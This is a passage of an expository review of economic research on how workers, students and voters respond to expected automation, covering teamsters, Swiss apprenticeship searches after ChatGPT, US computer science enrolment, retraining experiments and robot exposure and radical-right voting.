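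A study that starts too late can also miss part of the decline in employment. The occupation lost about 244,000 workers between 1910 and 1930, but a study starting in 1920 would find a loss of only about 173,000. A study that starts while the rent is high will overstate the damage to wages, because it will count the end of the rent as part of that damage.

The researchers linked men's records from one census to the next to see who became teamsters and who left the occupation. Men who were 20 in 1910 were only about 66 percent as likely to become teamsters over the next decade as men who were 20 in 1900. Those who were already teamsters were about 80 percent as likely to remain teamsters as their counterparts a decade earlier. The oldest men were more likely than their earlier counterparts both to become teamsters and to remain teamsters. General laborers, a large occupation that many teamsters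 came from or moved to, showed no comparable pattern by age.

The wage evidence is weaker. Cavounidis and colleagues compared union pay scales for teamsters in five cities with those for trades that had once paid about the same. By 1919, teamsters' relative pay was 8.1 percent higher than in 1913–16, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Their relative pay then fell by 19.8 percent in a single year. But the data start in 1913, after the threat had appeared, so they provide no baseline from before it. The rise also came during and just after a war that may have increased demand for haulage. The researchers respond that rail freight was roughly flat from 1916 to 1920, apart from a dip in 1919, which makes a haulage boom less likely but doesn't rule out a local one.

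The 2023 version of *Obsolescence Rents* adds the case of dressmakers and milliners, whose work moved to factories as department stores began selling ready-made clothes. Their numbers outside factories levelled off between 1900 and 1910 and collapsed in the next decade, and the workforce aged similarly. No wage data exist for them, so this case can't show whether they received a rent.

A more recent test uses estimates that the Oxford researchers Frey and Osborne published in 2013 of how likely each of 702 occupations was to be computerised by 2030. Cavounidis and colleagues followed the 301 largest occupations they could match to US survey data from 2005 to 2019. Compared with an occupation rated at no risk, one rated certain to be computerised had employment growth about 3.5 percent a year lower and weekly earnings growth about 0.4 percent a year higher. Its workers' average age also rose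 by an extra 0.06 years each year.

The combination of slower job growth and faster pay growth suggests that workers were staying away from these occupations, because a fall in employers' demand should have reduced both. The pattern was smaller but still present when the researchers kept only occupations that grew until 2013 and did not shrink by more than 18 percent afterwards.

Even so, nobody asked these workers about their beliefs, and expert risk scores are a poor substitute. Controlling for workers' age, education and other traits cut the earnings estimate for the whole period by more than half and left it statistically insignificant, although the estimate for 2013–19 hardly changed. Many occupations that Frey and Osborne rated as risky are also low-paid, and higher minimum wages or a tight labor market may have raised pay in them during those years.

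The threat that self-driving trucks pose to today's truck drivers prompted the study. Data on the drivers' pay and numbers conflict, and Cavounidis and colleagues draw no conclusion from them. They also compare entry into trucking in 2015–18 with entry in 2005–06, relative to similar low-risk occupations. Entry fell sharply among men aged 30 to 45 and rose among older men, except those close to retirement. Contrary to the model, it hardly changed among men under 30, who have the most to lose. The trucking evidence is therefore suggestive at best, and weaker than the evidence on teamsters.

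### Swiss apprenticeship searches after ChatGPT

The release of ChatGPT allows a sharper comparison because it has a precise date, 30 November 2022. *This Time It's Different* (Goller, Gschwendt and Wolter, 2023) studied its effect on Swiss teenagers. Most of them start an apprenticeship after compulsory school, choosing from about 240 occupations and training for three or four years. They begin looking for one about a year ahead, so many were deciding when ChatGPT was released.

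The data are daily counts of searches on the national platform for apprenticeship vacancies, by occupation and canton, from January 2021 to June 2023. Users are looking for specific openings and employers' contact details, so these searches are more serious than casual browsing. The researchers compared searches before and after the launch, allowing for the season, the day of the week, holidays and the popularity of each occupation.

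Searches fell by about 8 percent on average. They fell by about 5 percent for occupations consisting mainly of manual tasks and 14 percent for mainly cognitive ones, reaching about 18 percent for routine cognitive work. Searches fell by about 15 percent for occupations with the highest requirements in the local language and about 5 percent for those with the lowest. By contrast, they fell most for occupations that required the least mathematics. Teenagers were therefore turning away from work that a language model seemed likely to do.

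Job loss can't easily explain these results. The number of open vacancies did not fall significantly, and there was no sign of a decline in the weeks before the launch. But nobody surveyed the teenagers' beliefs, so the evidence that they feared automation is the pattern across occupations. The fall in searches for manual work may reflect general uncertainty, as the researchers suggest, or something unrelated to AI. If the cause was unrelated to AI and affected all occupations equally, the effect of AI on cognitive occupations was about 9 percent rather than 14.

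The estimate of how long the fall lasted also has a problem. The main comparison gives each year its own average level of searches, and all the 2023 data come after the launch. If these are calendar years, the 2023 average absorbs any lasting decline, so the 8 percent figure depends almost entirely on December 2022. Without the controls for year, month and occupation, the fall over the seven months after the launch is about 6 percent.

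The version published in 2025 uses several methods, including one that compares the break at the launch with a break where the launch should have had no effect. It confirms a strong decline in the short and medium term. It also finds that the number of signed apprenticeship contracts did not fall, but that applicants for commercial apprenticeships, the most widely offered kind, became weaker. Employers probably filled their places with people they would otherwise have turned down. If so, the teenagers' reluctance changed who trained for office work without changing the number of trainees.

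### What a safer career is worth to teenagers

Teenagers may search less for office work because they fear losing the job or because they don't want to work with AI all day, and a drop in searches can't distinguish between these reasons. Gschwendt, Viarengo and Zöllner (2026) separated the two with a choice experiment in *Generative AI and Career Choices*. In early 2025, they showed 7,285 Swiss adolescents, aged about 15, three pairs of imaginary training programs and asked which one in each pair they would choose. The programs led to occupations that differed in monthly pay, the share of tasks done with generative AI, whether workers continued their education, and the risk that technology would completely replace the occupation within five years.

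The average respondent wanted 853 Swiss francs more a month, about 12 percent of a typical salary of 7,000 francs, to accept a replacement risk 20 percentage points higher. Respondents wanted only 113 francs more to accept a 20-point increase in the share of tasks done with AI. When the researchers allowed the effect of AI use to vary with the change in replacement risk, respondents were willing to give up 101 francs a month for more AI use, provided that the risk stayed the same and neither occupation involved continuing education. If the risk rose as well, they wanted 117 francs for the additional AI use, on top of what they wanted for the risk itself. Respondents therefore mostly disliked the risk of being replaced, although they also disliked further increases in AI use when it was already high.

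Girls were more averse than boys to both replacement risk and AI use. They wanted 920 francs to accept the additional replacement risk, compared with 790 for boys, and 187 francs to accept the additional AI use, compared with 49 for boys. Neither school grades nor a preference for working with people or by hand explained the gap in attitudes to AI use.

The rule from the $3,000 example also gives the loss these teenagers seem to have in mind. Raising the five-year risk from 10 to 30 percent adds about 4.8 percentage points to the yearly risk. Dividing the extra pay of about 10,200 francs a year by 0.048 gives a loss of roughly 213,000 francs, or two and a half years' salary. Losing a trade after years of training could plausibly cost that much.

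The estimate of 853 francs is uncertain because it is almost as large as the biggest pay difference the teenagers saw, with salaries ranging only from 6,500 to 7,500 francs. Their choices also had no consequences for them. They had recently made a real career decision or were about to make one, which may have made their answers more realistic, but the researchers say they did not set out to predict career choices.

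### Computer science and the other exposed majors

Two sets of US figures seem to conflict. *How exposed is higher education to Artificial Intelligence?* (Light, 2026) finds little response to ChatGPT in student enrolment. But the National Student Clearinghouse, which collects enrolment records from American colleges, released data in October 2026 showing that undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science had fallen by more than 12 percent in a year, according to Business Standard.

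Light scored 52 fields of study by how far the tasks in their course descriptions overlap with what language models can do. He compared enrolment in more and less exposed fields at about 1,000 colleges. Enrolment in the two groups had moved in parallel before ChatGPT. By 2025–26, a field one standard deviation more exposed than another had lost about an extra 1.5 percent of its enrolment. Part of this small gap comes from a move away from English and other writing-heavy subjects that began long before ChatGPT.

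Timing explains some of the difference, because Light's data end in 2025–26, before the 12 percent drop. Computer science lost 18 percent of its undergraduates over the two years to fall 2026, which implies a drop of only 6 or 7 percent in the first year. Light's data do include the start of the decline, since 2025–26 was the first year in two decades that computer science's share of enrolment fell.

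Total enrolment also reacts slowly because it includes students who chose their major years ago. Suppose a department has four classes of 100 students, and the next two entering classes have only 64 each. After two years it has 328 students, 18 percent fewer than before, although each entering class is 36 percent smaller. Figures for individual classes can therefore show a change sooner. At Carleton College in Minnesota, MarketWatch (2026) found 73 computer science majors among the seniors and 34 among the juniors.

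Averaging across fields also hides much of the decline. For example, computer science could be two standard deviations more exposed to AI than the average field and lose 12 percent of its enrolment while enrolment in the other 51 fields stays the same. If every field counts equally, the estimated effect would be a fall of only about half a log point per standard deviation of exposure (2 × 12 / 52). The average response to AI exposure can therefore be small even when enrolment in one major falls sharply.

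The two sources also differ in that Light counts seats in courses, while the Clearinghouse counts students by program. A biology student who takes one programming course therefore adds to computer science enrolment only in Light's data. This difference may matter more than usual now, since ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026) describes wide interest in the subject even as enrolment in the degree declines.

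The figures no longer conflict after accounting for these differences, but it remains unclear why students are leaving computer science. Possible reasons include fear of AI and weak hiring for entry-level software jobs. The weak hiring may have begun for reasons other than AI, since the technology downturn of early 2022 came before ChatGPT.

Some evidence suggests that hiring matters a good deal. According to Light, computer science enrolment fell much further after the dot-com bubble burst in the early 2000s, before chatbots were a concern, than it has recently. The recent decline also came late. At the University of Tennessee in Knoxville, the number of computer science undergraduates kept growing until 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, and then fell by 17 percent in one year. Swiss teenagers, by contrast, changed their searches within weeks of the release. American students commit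 to a major later and more gradually, which explains some of the delay, but sudden fear of AI would not easily explain why enrolment kept growing for two years.

Third, the National Student Clearinghouse found in fall 2025 that students were moving to applied, data-focused and health-related programs rather than abandoning science and technology. Light's measure puts statistics and data science at the top of the exposure ranking along with computer science, so a student avoiding AI exposure would have little reason to move to data-focused programs. But most students don't know these scores and may think data skills will go well with AI.

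A Clearinghouse researcher told KQED that the fall in international students had also contributed to the decline in computer science enrolment, along with the rise of AI. The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master's Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) lists limits on federal loans to graduate students among the pressures on enrolment. Those limits can't explain the fall among undergraduates, so the undergraduate figure is better for judging the effect of expectations.

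Weak hiring and fear of AI are difficult to separate because students judge their prospects partly by what happens to recent graduates. A first-year student who changes major after hearing that last year's class can't find work hasn't lost a job, so the change is still a response to expectation. But it is a response to expected automation only if the student thinks machines are the reason graduates can't find work. To test this, researchers would need to ask students about both AI and hiring before they choose a major, then follow their choices. The enrolment records don't include students' reasons, so the 12 percent fall is best read as an upper limit on how much automation fears reduced enrolment in the major that year, unless other influences were pushing students towards the major.

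### What students say and what they do

Stated changes of field are much larger than recorded ones. In the King's College London survey, 30 percent of British university students said they would choose a different undergraduate degree because of AI. In the American records, enrolment has shifted between more and less exposed fields by about 1.5 percent per standard deviation of exposure. Even computer science, the most conspicuous case, lost 18 percent of its enrolment in two years. The Swiss evidence shows a similar gap between stages of the same decision, as searches fell but signed contracts did not.

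The survey and the enrolment records measure different things, so exaggeration does not explain the whole gap between them. Enrolment records show only net changes. If 15 of 100 students leave exposed fields because of AI and 15 others enter them because they hope to benefit from it, 30 have changed field but total enrolment in exposed fields stays the same. The survey also asked students to imagine choosing again, while most students in the records had already chosen and would lose time and money by switching.

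Stated intentions are a reasonable guide to which fields worry people, but they poorly predict how many will leave, because real choices are constrained. A student who regrets studying accounting may not know which other subject would be safer, a popular nursing program may be full, and employers decide how many apprentices they take. Among the measures here, the number of new entrants to a field is probably the most useful for early warning, because entrants have made a real choice and have little to lose by choosing something else.

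### How avoiding a trade could speed its automation

Workers who leave or avoid a trade because they expect it to be automated may speed up its automation. When young people stay away, employers have to pay more for the workers who remain, and a machine that was slightly too expensive becomes worth buying. Suppose a driver costs a company $60,000 a year and an automated truck that does the same work costs $62,000, so the company keeps the driver. If fear of automation discourages enough new drivers to raise the driver's pay by $3,000, the truck becomes $1,000 cheaper than the driver, and the company has a reason to switch even though the technology has not improved.

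Gschwendt and colleagues warn that firms short of skilled workers may invest more in automation or move work abroad, but their experiment did not test this. The model of obsolescence rents leaves out this effect on automation because the technology arrives with a fixed probability that does not depend on wages. If high wages made the technology more likely to arrive, young workers would have another reason to avoid the occupation, which could then shrink faster than the model predicts.

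Several things could weaken the effect. Higher pay attracts older workers, who fill part of the gap. In Switzerland, employers found enough apprentices despite the fall in searches, so there was no shortage in the number of contracts. A small rise in wages will not make a machine that is far from ready worth buying. The teamsters' case doesn't settle the question, because although their pay rose shortly before trucks replaced them, the war had also left the country with surplus military vehicles to sell and factories that could mass-produce trucks.

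The same process could make the eventual change less painful. An occupation that young people have avoided for a decade has fewer workers to displace, and a larger share of them are close to retirement. That might leave fewer people with a reason to protest, though some would remain. In 1920, ten years after the threat from trucks became visible, about 350,000 American men still drove horses for a living.

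## Estimating schooling and retraining after economic shocks

College enrolment in the United States rose faster in places where factories installed more robots. In *Automation and Human Capital Adjustment*, Di Giacomo and Lerch (2023) compared local labor markets between 1993 and 2007, using a shift-share measure of robot adoption, and estimated that four more people enrolled for each additional robot. The increase came mainly from community colleges, which mostly offer two-year courses. Many of these students lived in places that had already lost jobs, so they may have enrolled because of those losses, because they expected more automation, or both. Swiss teenagers, by contrast, changed their apprenticeship searches after ChatGPT's release without any fall in vacancies.

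Four enrolments per robot is a lot compared with the number of jobs that robots eliminated. In an article about an earlier version of the study, Di Giacomo and Lerch put the number of robots added in those years at 120,000 and cited an estimate that these robots eliminated half a million jobs, or about four per robot. That would be roughly one enrolment for every job lost. The article gives a lower rate of one enrolment for every three displaced workers, but it also reports five enrolments per robot. Both figures can be true only if each robot displaced 15 workers and most of them soon found other jobs.

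Ordinary layoffs send far fewer people to college. Goodman and Winkelmann (2025), in *Labor Market Strength and Declining Community College Enrollment*, cite a study by Foote and Grosz in which two-year colleges gained three students for every hundred workers laid off. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because the robot estimate covers more than a decade and includes jobs that employers never created as well as jobs they cut. Still, the gap suggests that many of the extra students were school leavers who had never worked in a factory but once would have. The robot estimate may also be too high, because a few industries account for most of the variation in American robot adoption.

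### Cheaper study or a more valuable degree

Di Giacomo and Lerch attribute the rise mainly to lower opportunity costs. The opportunity cost of studying is whatever the student gives up to do it, which for most people is a wage. A simple rule shows how this differs from a response to expected automation. A person enrols if:

G > T + F

G is the extra money the person expects to earn later because of the course, T is tuition, and F is the earnings they give up while studying.

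In the opportunity-cost account, automation can raise enrolment by reducing the earnings that students expect to give up. Suppose a two-year course costs $8,000 and should add $50,000 to later earnings. A school leaver has a 90 percent chance of getting work at the local factory, which pays $25,000 a year. Expected forgone earnings over the two years are 0.9 × $50,000, or $45,000, so the total cost is $53,000 and the school leaver doesn't enrol. If robots reduce the chance of factory work to 70 percent, forgone earnings fall to $35,000 and the total cost to $43,000, so enrolling becomes worthwhile.

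Now suppose the factory is hiring as before, but the school leaver reads that machines will take over most jobs that don't require a degree. If that raises the expected gain from the course to $60,000, which is more than the original cost of $53,000, the school leaver enrols only because of a changed expectation.

In practice, robots often change both sides of the rule. If factory work is scarce now and will stay scarce, the student gives up less by studying and also has more to gain from a degree. A count of enrolments can't separate the two, but the accounts differ in other predictions:

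| Question | If study is cheaper because jobs are scarce | If people expect machines to change future jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Who enrols? | People who would otherwise be working nearby | Also people with secure jobs, and pupils too young to work |
| In what field? | Any field, with no special reason to avoid threatened ones | Fields that seem safer from machines |
| What happens when jobs return? | Enrolment falls back, and some students leave early | Enrolment stays up for as long as the belief lasts |
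| Which news matters? | Mainly the state of the local job market | National news too, even where local jobs are plentiful |

The robot study gives mixed results on these questions. The new students were mostly aged 18 to 35 and chose cheap local colleges, as one would expect if local jobs had become scarce. But graduations also shifted toward applied fields such as engineering and computer science. Students may have been preparing for a more automated economy, or more people may simply have been attending community colleges, where applied courses are common.

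Di Giacomo and Lerch base their conclusion on the college wage premium, the gap in pay between graduates and other workers. In the published study, they find that a rising premium was not the main reason enrolment increased, although they had written in an earlier article that young people enrolled partly because they saw the gap widening. Even if the published finding is right, it doesn't rule out an effect of expectations on enrolment. The premium measures current pay, but a student may enrol for fear of what will happen in ten years, or because a degree makes unemployment less likely.

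It is also hard to check whether enrolment falls back, because factories seldom remove their robots. Researchers have learned more about that prediction from recessions and booms.

### What happens when jobs return

In American data from before the 2008 recession, a one-percentage-point rise in a county's unemployment rate increased first-time enrolment at community colleges by about 2 percent, according to Goodman and Winkelmann. Enrolment at four-year colleges hardly changed. The stronger job market after the recession accounts for more than 60 percent of the fall in new community-college students between 2009 and 2019.

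Many people whose decision to enrol depends on the job market don't finish their courses. The share of American 25-year-olds with an associate degree, the usual two-year qualification, has stayed at 8 to 9 percent since 2010, even though enrolment has fallen sharply. People who enrol because they expect a degree to protect them from automation have a reason to finish. The American figures look more like people enrolling for lack of anything better to do and leaving when they are offered a job.

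Booms have the opposite effect. Black, McKinnish and Sanders studied the Appalachian coal boom of the 1970s and found that high-school enrolment fell in coal counties while wages were high, then recovered in the bust. Cascio and Narayan found that more teenage boys dropped out of school in parts of the United States where fracking created jobs. In Mexico, David Atkin estimated that for every 25 jobs that new export factories created, one pupil left school after ninth grade instead of staying until twelfth. Charles, Hurst and Notowidigdo found that housing booms in the 2000s also drew Americans away from two-year colleges.

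Greenland and Lopresti found that high-school graduation rose more in the American areas most exposed to the growth of Chinese imports, which destroyed jobs. Robots and Chinese imports therefore both increased schooling, although automation did not threaten the workers who lost their jobs to imports. At least part of the robot effect would probably have occurred even if nobody had thought about automation.

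These shocks also change beliefs, so they don't isolate the effect of opportunity cost. A boy who leaves school to work on a drilling rig may assume that the high pay will last. A better test would compare how robots and imports affect enrolment in places that lost equal numbers of jobs, as Chugunova and colleagues did for voter turnout. If enrolment rose more where robots replaced workers, job scarcity could not be the only reason.

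*Community colleges are already the AI safe harbor* (Community College Daily, 2026) reports that community college enrolment grew by 5.4 percent, or 288,000 students, in the year to spring 2025, and takes this as a sign that students see the colleges as a refuge. Goodman and Winkelmann's estimate implies that unemployment would have to rise by 2.7 percentage points to increase the number of new students that much. It rose by far less, so scarce jobs are a poor explanation for the growth. The evidence that AI caused it is not much stronger, because the colleges were still recovering from the pandemic, when they lost nearly a tenth of their students in a single year.

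### When a downturn makes pupils doubt a degree

In Germany, higher unemployment reduces university enrolment. Leibing (2026), in *Skill Substitution, Expectations, and the Business Cycle*, studied more than six million people who left school between 1995 and 2018 with the Abitur, which entitles them to enter any university. When unemployment in their state was one percentage point above its long-run trend in their last year of school, the share who enrolled within a year was 2.1 percentage points lower (the average was 71 percent). Forgone earnings alone would have led to higher enrolment. Nearly all of the fall was at academic universities, which teach general skills, while enrolment at the more practical universities of applied sciences hardly changed.

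Surveys of pupils half a year before they finished school suggest that enrolment fell because of their beliefs about job prospects. When unemployment was high, pupils rated graduates' job prospects lower and were less likely to say they would enrol, but their view of prospects after an apprenticeship stayed about the same. The national unemployment rate explained most of the fall in enrolment, while differences in unemployment between a state and the rest of the country had no significant effect on total enrolment. Pupils thus seem to have reacted more to national conditions than to local ones, as the expectation account predicts.

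Leibing's estimate shrinks to about 1.1 points with some other methods of removing long-run trends, though it remains statistically significant. The national unemployment rate has only one value a year, so although the study covers six million school leavers, it has far fewer independent shocks. Parents who have lost income in a recession may also be less able to support a child through years of study, which would reduce enrolment whatever the child believed.

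The difference between the two countries probably comes from what people can do instead of college. A German with an Abitur can take an apprenticeship, which pays a wage and ends in a recognised qualification. For many Americans undecided about community college, the alternative is a low-paid job with no training, and when that job disappears they give up little by enrolling. Applying the American robot estimate to a country with a strong apprenticeship system would be a mistake.

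The German pupils' beliefs were also largely wrong, because graduates are less vulnerable to recessions than other workers. Leibing thinks the pupils assumed that current conditions would continue. If people form expectations about automation the same way, they may choose safer training only after many others have lost work.

### Women's enrolment and the decline of routine jobs

Automation has also removed jobs more gradually, as office machines and computers took over routine tasks such as filing and answering telephones. In *Non-College Occupations, Workplace Routinization, and the Gender Gap in College Enrollment*, Chuan and Zhang (2022) argue that the loss of these jobs helps explain why American women overtook men in college enrollment. In 1970, more than 70 percent of young working women without a college education were in highly routine occupations.

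Chuan and Zhang compared local labor markets between 1960 and 2000. A place with a growing population might lose routine jobs for reasons that also affect college attendance, so they predicted each area's losses from its mix of industries in 1950 and from national changes in office work, which they measured with newspaper job advertisements. Each additional percentage point of routinization (the displacement of routine work) raised the share of young women who went to college by about 0.6 percentage points. That amounts to a difference of more than 3 points between an area at the 25th percentile of routinization and one at the 75th. They found no consistent effect on men.

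The comparison with men makes general alarm about technology an unlikely cause. Men and women in the same town would have heard the same news about computers, but only the women, whose jobs were the ones disappearing, responded clearly. The comparison doesn't show whether women enrolled because there was less office work at the time or because they expected even less of it later. Chuan and Zhang also built a model in which people look ahead when they choose their education. In that model, routinization accounts for 63 percent of the growth in women's enrolment from 1980 to 2000, compared with 23 percent for men. Because the model assumes that people look ahead, those percentages aren't evidence that they did.

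### Choosing a different track or field

Opportunity cost explains the decision to enroll better than the choice of field, because a student forgoes about the same wage in a welding course as in a nursing course of the same length. If students move from one field to another after a shock, they have probably changed their minds about which field will pay.

Bennett, Liu and Salvanes (2023), in *The Decline of Routine Tasks, Education Investments, and Intergenerational Mobility*, studied educational choices in Norway, where pupils pick an academic or a vocational track at about 16. They compared pupils in areas more and less exposed to the national decline in routine work between 2003 and 2013. The average decline over the decade reduced the share of young people who completed a vocational course in the trades by 0.8 percentage points, from about 11 percent. It also raised the share in college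 at age 21 by 1.2 points, from about 38 percent. Educational trends had not differed beforehand between areas that later lost more routine work and areas that lost less.

The clearest evidence that pupils respond to future prospects comes from those with the best grades. Their overall college enrolment did not change, but enrolment in science, technology, engineering, mathematics and medicine rose by 1.3 points and enrolment in other subjects fell by 1.2. Most of these pupils would have gone to college anyway, so scarce local jobs can't explain the change in subjects by reducing the earnings they gave up to study.

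Among pupils in the bottom quarter for grades, by contrast, college enrolment rose by 1.1 percentage points, a large change in a group where only about one in twenty enrols. Both accounts could apply to these pupils. Bennett and colleagues found that the decline in routine work reduced the pay of people with trades qualifications, so pupils gave up less by going to college. They also found that it widened the pay gap between those workers and college graduates, so pupils had more to gain from going. They did not ask pupils what they expected to earn. Their estimate of how strongly pupils respond to expected pay uses actual pay changes, so it is correct only if pupils predicted those changes accurately.

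Riley Acton found that community-college students in Michigan also avoid industries with recent local layoffs. Fewer chose programs that led to jobs in those industries, and more chose other vocational programs. Most of these students had not been laid off themselves. They seem to have learned from their neighbors' job losses that the field was risky, and chose based on that expectation. But they expected more layoffs, which imports or a weak car market could have caused as easily as automation. The recent fall in computer science enrolment is hard to interpret for the same reason.

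### Minimum wages and automatable jobs

A minimum-wage rise makes machines cheaper relative to workers, so it could speed up automation on a date announced in advance. Lordan and Neumark used American data from 1980 to 2015 and found that higher minimum wages reduced the share of low-skilled workers' jobs that were in automatable occupations. They followed employment and did not examine whether affected workers took up training.

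A wage increase could lead to more or less training. A rise from $12 to $15 an hour adds about $6,000 to the yearly pay of a full-time worker who keeps the job, so leaving work to study means giving up more income. But a worker who expects the employer to install a machine has more reason to study, and the higher pay could help cover tuition.

Many states phase in minimum wage increases over several years, which would allow a cleaner test. Researchers could compare training among workers in more and less automatable low-wage jobs after a state passes the law but before the first increase. Workers would not have lost anything yet, although some employers might already have stopped hiring. Researchers would also need to check whether workers connected the law with automation, since many might just look forward to a raise.

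### Experiments that tell workers about automation

Experiments avoid the problem of lost income because researchers change only what workers are told. In the German experiment by Lergetporer and colleagues, some workers in highly automatable occupations learned their occupation's automatability score. Compared with uninformed workers, they estimated the share of their own tasks that machines could do to be 12.9 percentage points higher. They also rated their chance of further training 4.6 points higher and their chance of retraining for a new occupation 5.2 points higher. Dividing 4.6 by 12.9 suggests that each extra point of perceived automatability increases the stated chance of further training by about a third of a point. This holds only if the information affected training plans through that belief and not, for example, by reminding people that training exists.

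The workers were also willing to give up an additional 2.6 percent of their wages while they trained. But when the survey offered information about courses and funding, the closest the experiment came to measuring an action, the informed group was no more likely to accept it than the uninformed group. The informed group also said they would retrain for occupations that were no less automatable than those the uninformed group chose, perhaps because they had been told only about their own occupations.

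Among workers who received no information, the stated chance of further training, which usually improves skills for the current job, rose with perceived automatability up to about 50 percent and then fell. The stated chance of retraining for another occupation kept rising. This is only a correlation, but people who expect their trade to disappear would plausibly see little point in getting better at it.

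In an American experiment, Golin and Rauh found no effect on workers' plans to retrain or change occupation. But workers who learned that their risk of losing their job to automation was higher than they had expected became more likely to say they would join a union. Some people may therefore respond to expected automation by trying to protect the job they have, and a study that measures only training would miss them.

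Some workers may change occupation without retraining. In *Worker Beliefs about Occupational Mobility*, Heß and Miano (2026) surveyed about 4,500 full-time workers in Germany and gave randomly chosen groups different facts about their own and similar occupations. Information about the risk of displacement by automation and AI raised workers' intention to look for work in another occupation by a modest 20 percent of a standard deviation. Information about pay in other occupations, or about not needing new training to enter them, raised it by 15 percent of a standard deviation. Workers tended to overestimate the retraining a move would require, so better information could lead a worried worker to move sooner and train less.

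The effects were still present nine months later, which is unusual evidence that such information does more than alarm people briefly. These are effects on intentions, but Heß and Miano have linked the survey to official employment records, which should eventually show whether people acted on them.

Reassuring information has less effect on plans. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg told people that automation had not reduced total employment, and this made them less worried. According to Lergetporer and colleagues' summary of the study, the information did not change what people said they would do at work. This may be because a fact about the whole economy can ease a general worry, but people can't infer much from it about their own jobs.

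Employers can also respond to information about automation. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), an experiment with German tax-advisory firms, reports that such information raised the share planning further staff training by about 5 percentage points, from 76 percent. Since most further training in Germany takes place within companies, a worker's training may reflect the employer's expectations more than the worker's own.

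*Adapting to AI* (Chuan 2026) is an experiment registered in April 2026 that will give students information about AI's effects on occupations and link their answers to employment records after graduation. It could show whether a change in beliefs lasts long enough to affect a career.

### Who does not respond

In the experiment by Lergetporer and colleagues, the information did not significantly change the training plans of workers over 60, who have little time left to benefit from new skills. It also had no significant effect on people who had qualified for university, or on workers in less automatable occupations, whose estimates of their own risk hardly changed. Better-educated people may respond differently to information about generative AI, because the survey took place before ChatGPT, when their jobs had lower automatability scores.

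Some workers want to train but can't. In the same survey, about 45 percent of workers named money as an obstacle to further training, the same share named a lack of employer support, and 35 percent named time. Telling people that their jobs are at risk removes none of these obstacles. People may therefore have feared automation even if a natural experiment finds no increase in training.

Poor returns to training don't seem to be the main obstacle to retraining, at least in the United States. *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* compares people who trained under federal workforce programs between 2012 and 2023 with similar people who received only help with their job search. Training raised the earnings of workers from occupations highly exposed to AI by about $1,470 a quarter. Workers from less exposed occupations gained more, and the gain was 29 percent smaller for those who trained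 for AI-intensive work. The comparison can't account for differences in motivation, so part of the $1,470 may reflect who chose to train.

People may also refuse training that would raise their earnings because they can't see themselves in the new job. In *Unwilling to Reskill?*, Delfino, Garnero and colleagues offered Italian jobseekers hypothetical choices between training courses for two occupations in high demand. Participants were willing to pay to train as information technology assistants, but would have needed compensation to train as construction technicians. Expected pay and social status explained some of the difference, but the most important individual factor was whether people felt the occupation suited someone like them. An office worker who expects AI to take over their job may therefore turn down a construction course and train for IT work, which could be just as exposed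 to AI.

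## Estimating votes, turnout and unrest after machines replace workers

Workers who can't or won't retrain may change how they vote, stop voting or attack the machines. In Western Europe, people more exposed to industrial robots have been more likely to vote for radical-right parties. In the United States, robots have reduced turnout in the places that gained the most robots. In 1830, English farm workers smashed threshing machines. Employers had already installed the machines in all three cases, which means many of the people who responded had already suffered losses as well as having more to fear.

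### Robots and the radical right in Western Europe

Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2019), in *We Were The Robots*, compared district results from 83 parliamentary elections in 14 countries between 1993 and 2016. They used a shift-share measure of the robots that manufacturers in each region added in the two years before an election. Their instrument for each country's robot adoption was adoption in the same industries in the other countries.

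Radical-right parties won 1.8 percentage points more of the vote in regions one standard deviation more exposed to robots, which is roughly 20 extra robots per 100,000 workers over two years. Their average share was 5.7 percent. Without the instrument, the estimate is less than half as large, perhaps because firms buy robots in good times, when voters are more content with mainstream parties. All the estimates compare regions in the same election, so they can't show how much robots added to the radical right's national vote.

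Robots also create winners and losers within a region, which regional averages hide. *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) therefore studied individual voters in 13 countries between 1999 and 2015. The study could not rely on scoring how easily each person's current job could be automated, because that would miss workers whom robots had already displaced. A car worker who loses his job to a robot and becomes a janitor now has a job that is hard to automate, and an unemployed person has no job to score.

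Their solution was to estimate which job each person would probably have held before the robots came. Using labor force surveys from the early 1990s, they worked out how age, sex, education and region predicted a person's occupation in each country. They applied those patterns to people interviewed years later, and weighted each possible occupation by its automatability, usually taken from Frey and Osborne's scores:

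exposure = growth in the country's robots × sum of (chance of holding each occupation × its automatability score)

Suppose someone's characteristics would have given them an even chance of being a machine operator (score 0.9) or a care worker (score 0.3). Their vulnerability is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.60. A neighbor with more education would have had a 10 percent chance of the first job and a 90 percent chance of the second, for a vulnerability of 0.36. If the country's stock of robots grew by 20 percent in the two years before the election, multiplying each vulnerability by 0.20 gives exposures of 0.120 and 0.072. The 2019 estimate implies that the first person is about 2.6 percentage points more likely than the neighbor to vote for the radical right.

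The best-known number from this research is a rise of 2.8 percentage points in the probability of voting for the radical right, against a baseline of 4.8 percent. Critical State's *Italian job part II* (2022), a newsletter article, quotes both figures but doesn't say how much extra exposure produces the rise. In the 2019 version, 2.8 points is the effect of one standard deviation of individual exposure, or 0.051 on the scale in the example. The published study almost certainly uses the same unit. Bocconi University, where the researchers work, reports a gap of 3.5 points between people at the 25th and 75th percentiles of exposure. Those percentiles are 1.35 standard deviations apart in a bell-shaped distribution, so an effect of 2.8 points per standard deviation would make the gap 3.8 points.

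Among 1,000 voters with a 4.8 percent chance of choosing the radical right, 48 would do so. If all of them were one standard deviation more exposed to automation, the number would be 76, a large relative increase, but the other 924 would still vote for someone else.

The instrument replaces a country's own robot growth with growth elsewhere in Europe, which domestic politics should not affect. This solves only part of the problem with the estimate. Everyone in a country faces the same robot growth before a given election, so their exposure differs only by age, sex, education and region. Less educated men may favor the radical right for reasons unrelated to robots, but Anelli and colleagues considered separate controls for these traits redundant and left them out of the main estimate. A stricter test would compare how often people with the same traits vote for the radical right when robots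 spread faster and when they spread slower.

The estimate hardly changed when the researchers allowed each region its own starting point and trend, or when they left out car workers. It fell from 2.8 to 2.1 points when they controlled for social class, basic values and attitudes to gay rights. Economic trouble can itself change people's values, so these controls may remove some of the real effect as well as some of the bias. The direction of the effect seems fairly secure, but 2.8 points is probably toward the upper end of the effect robots had.

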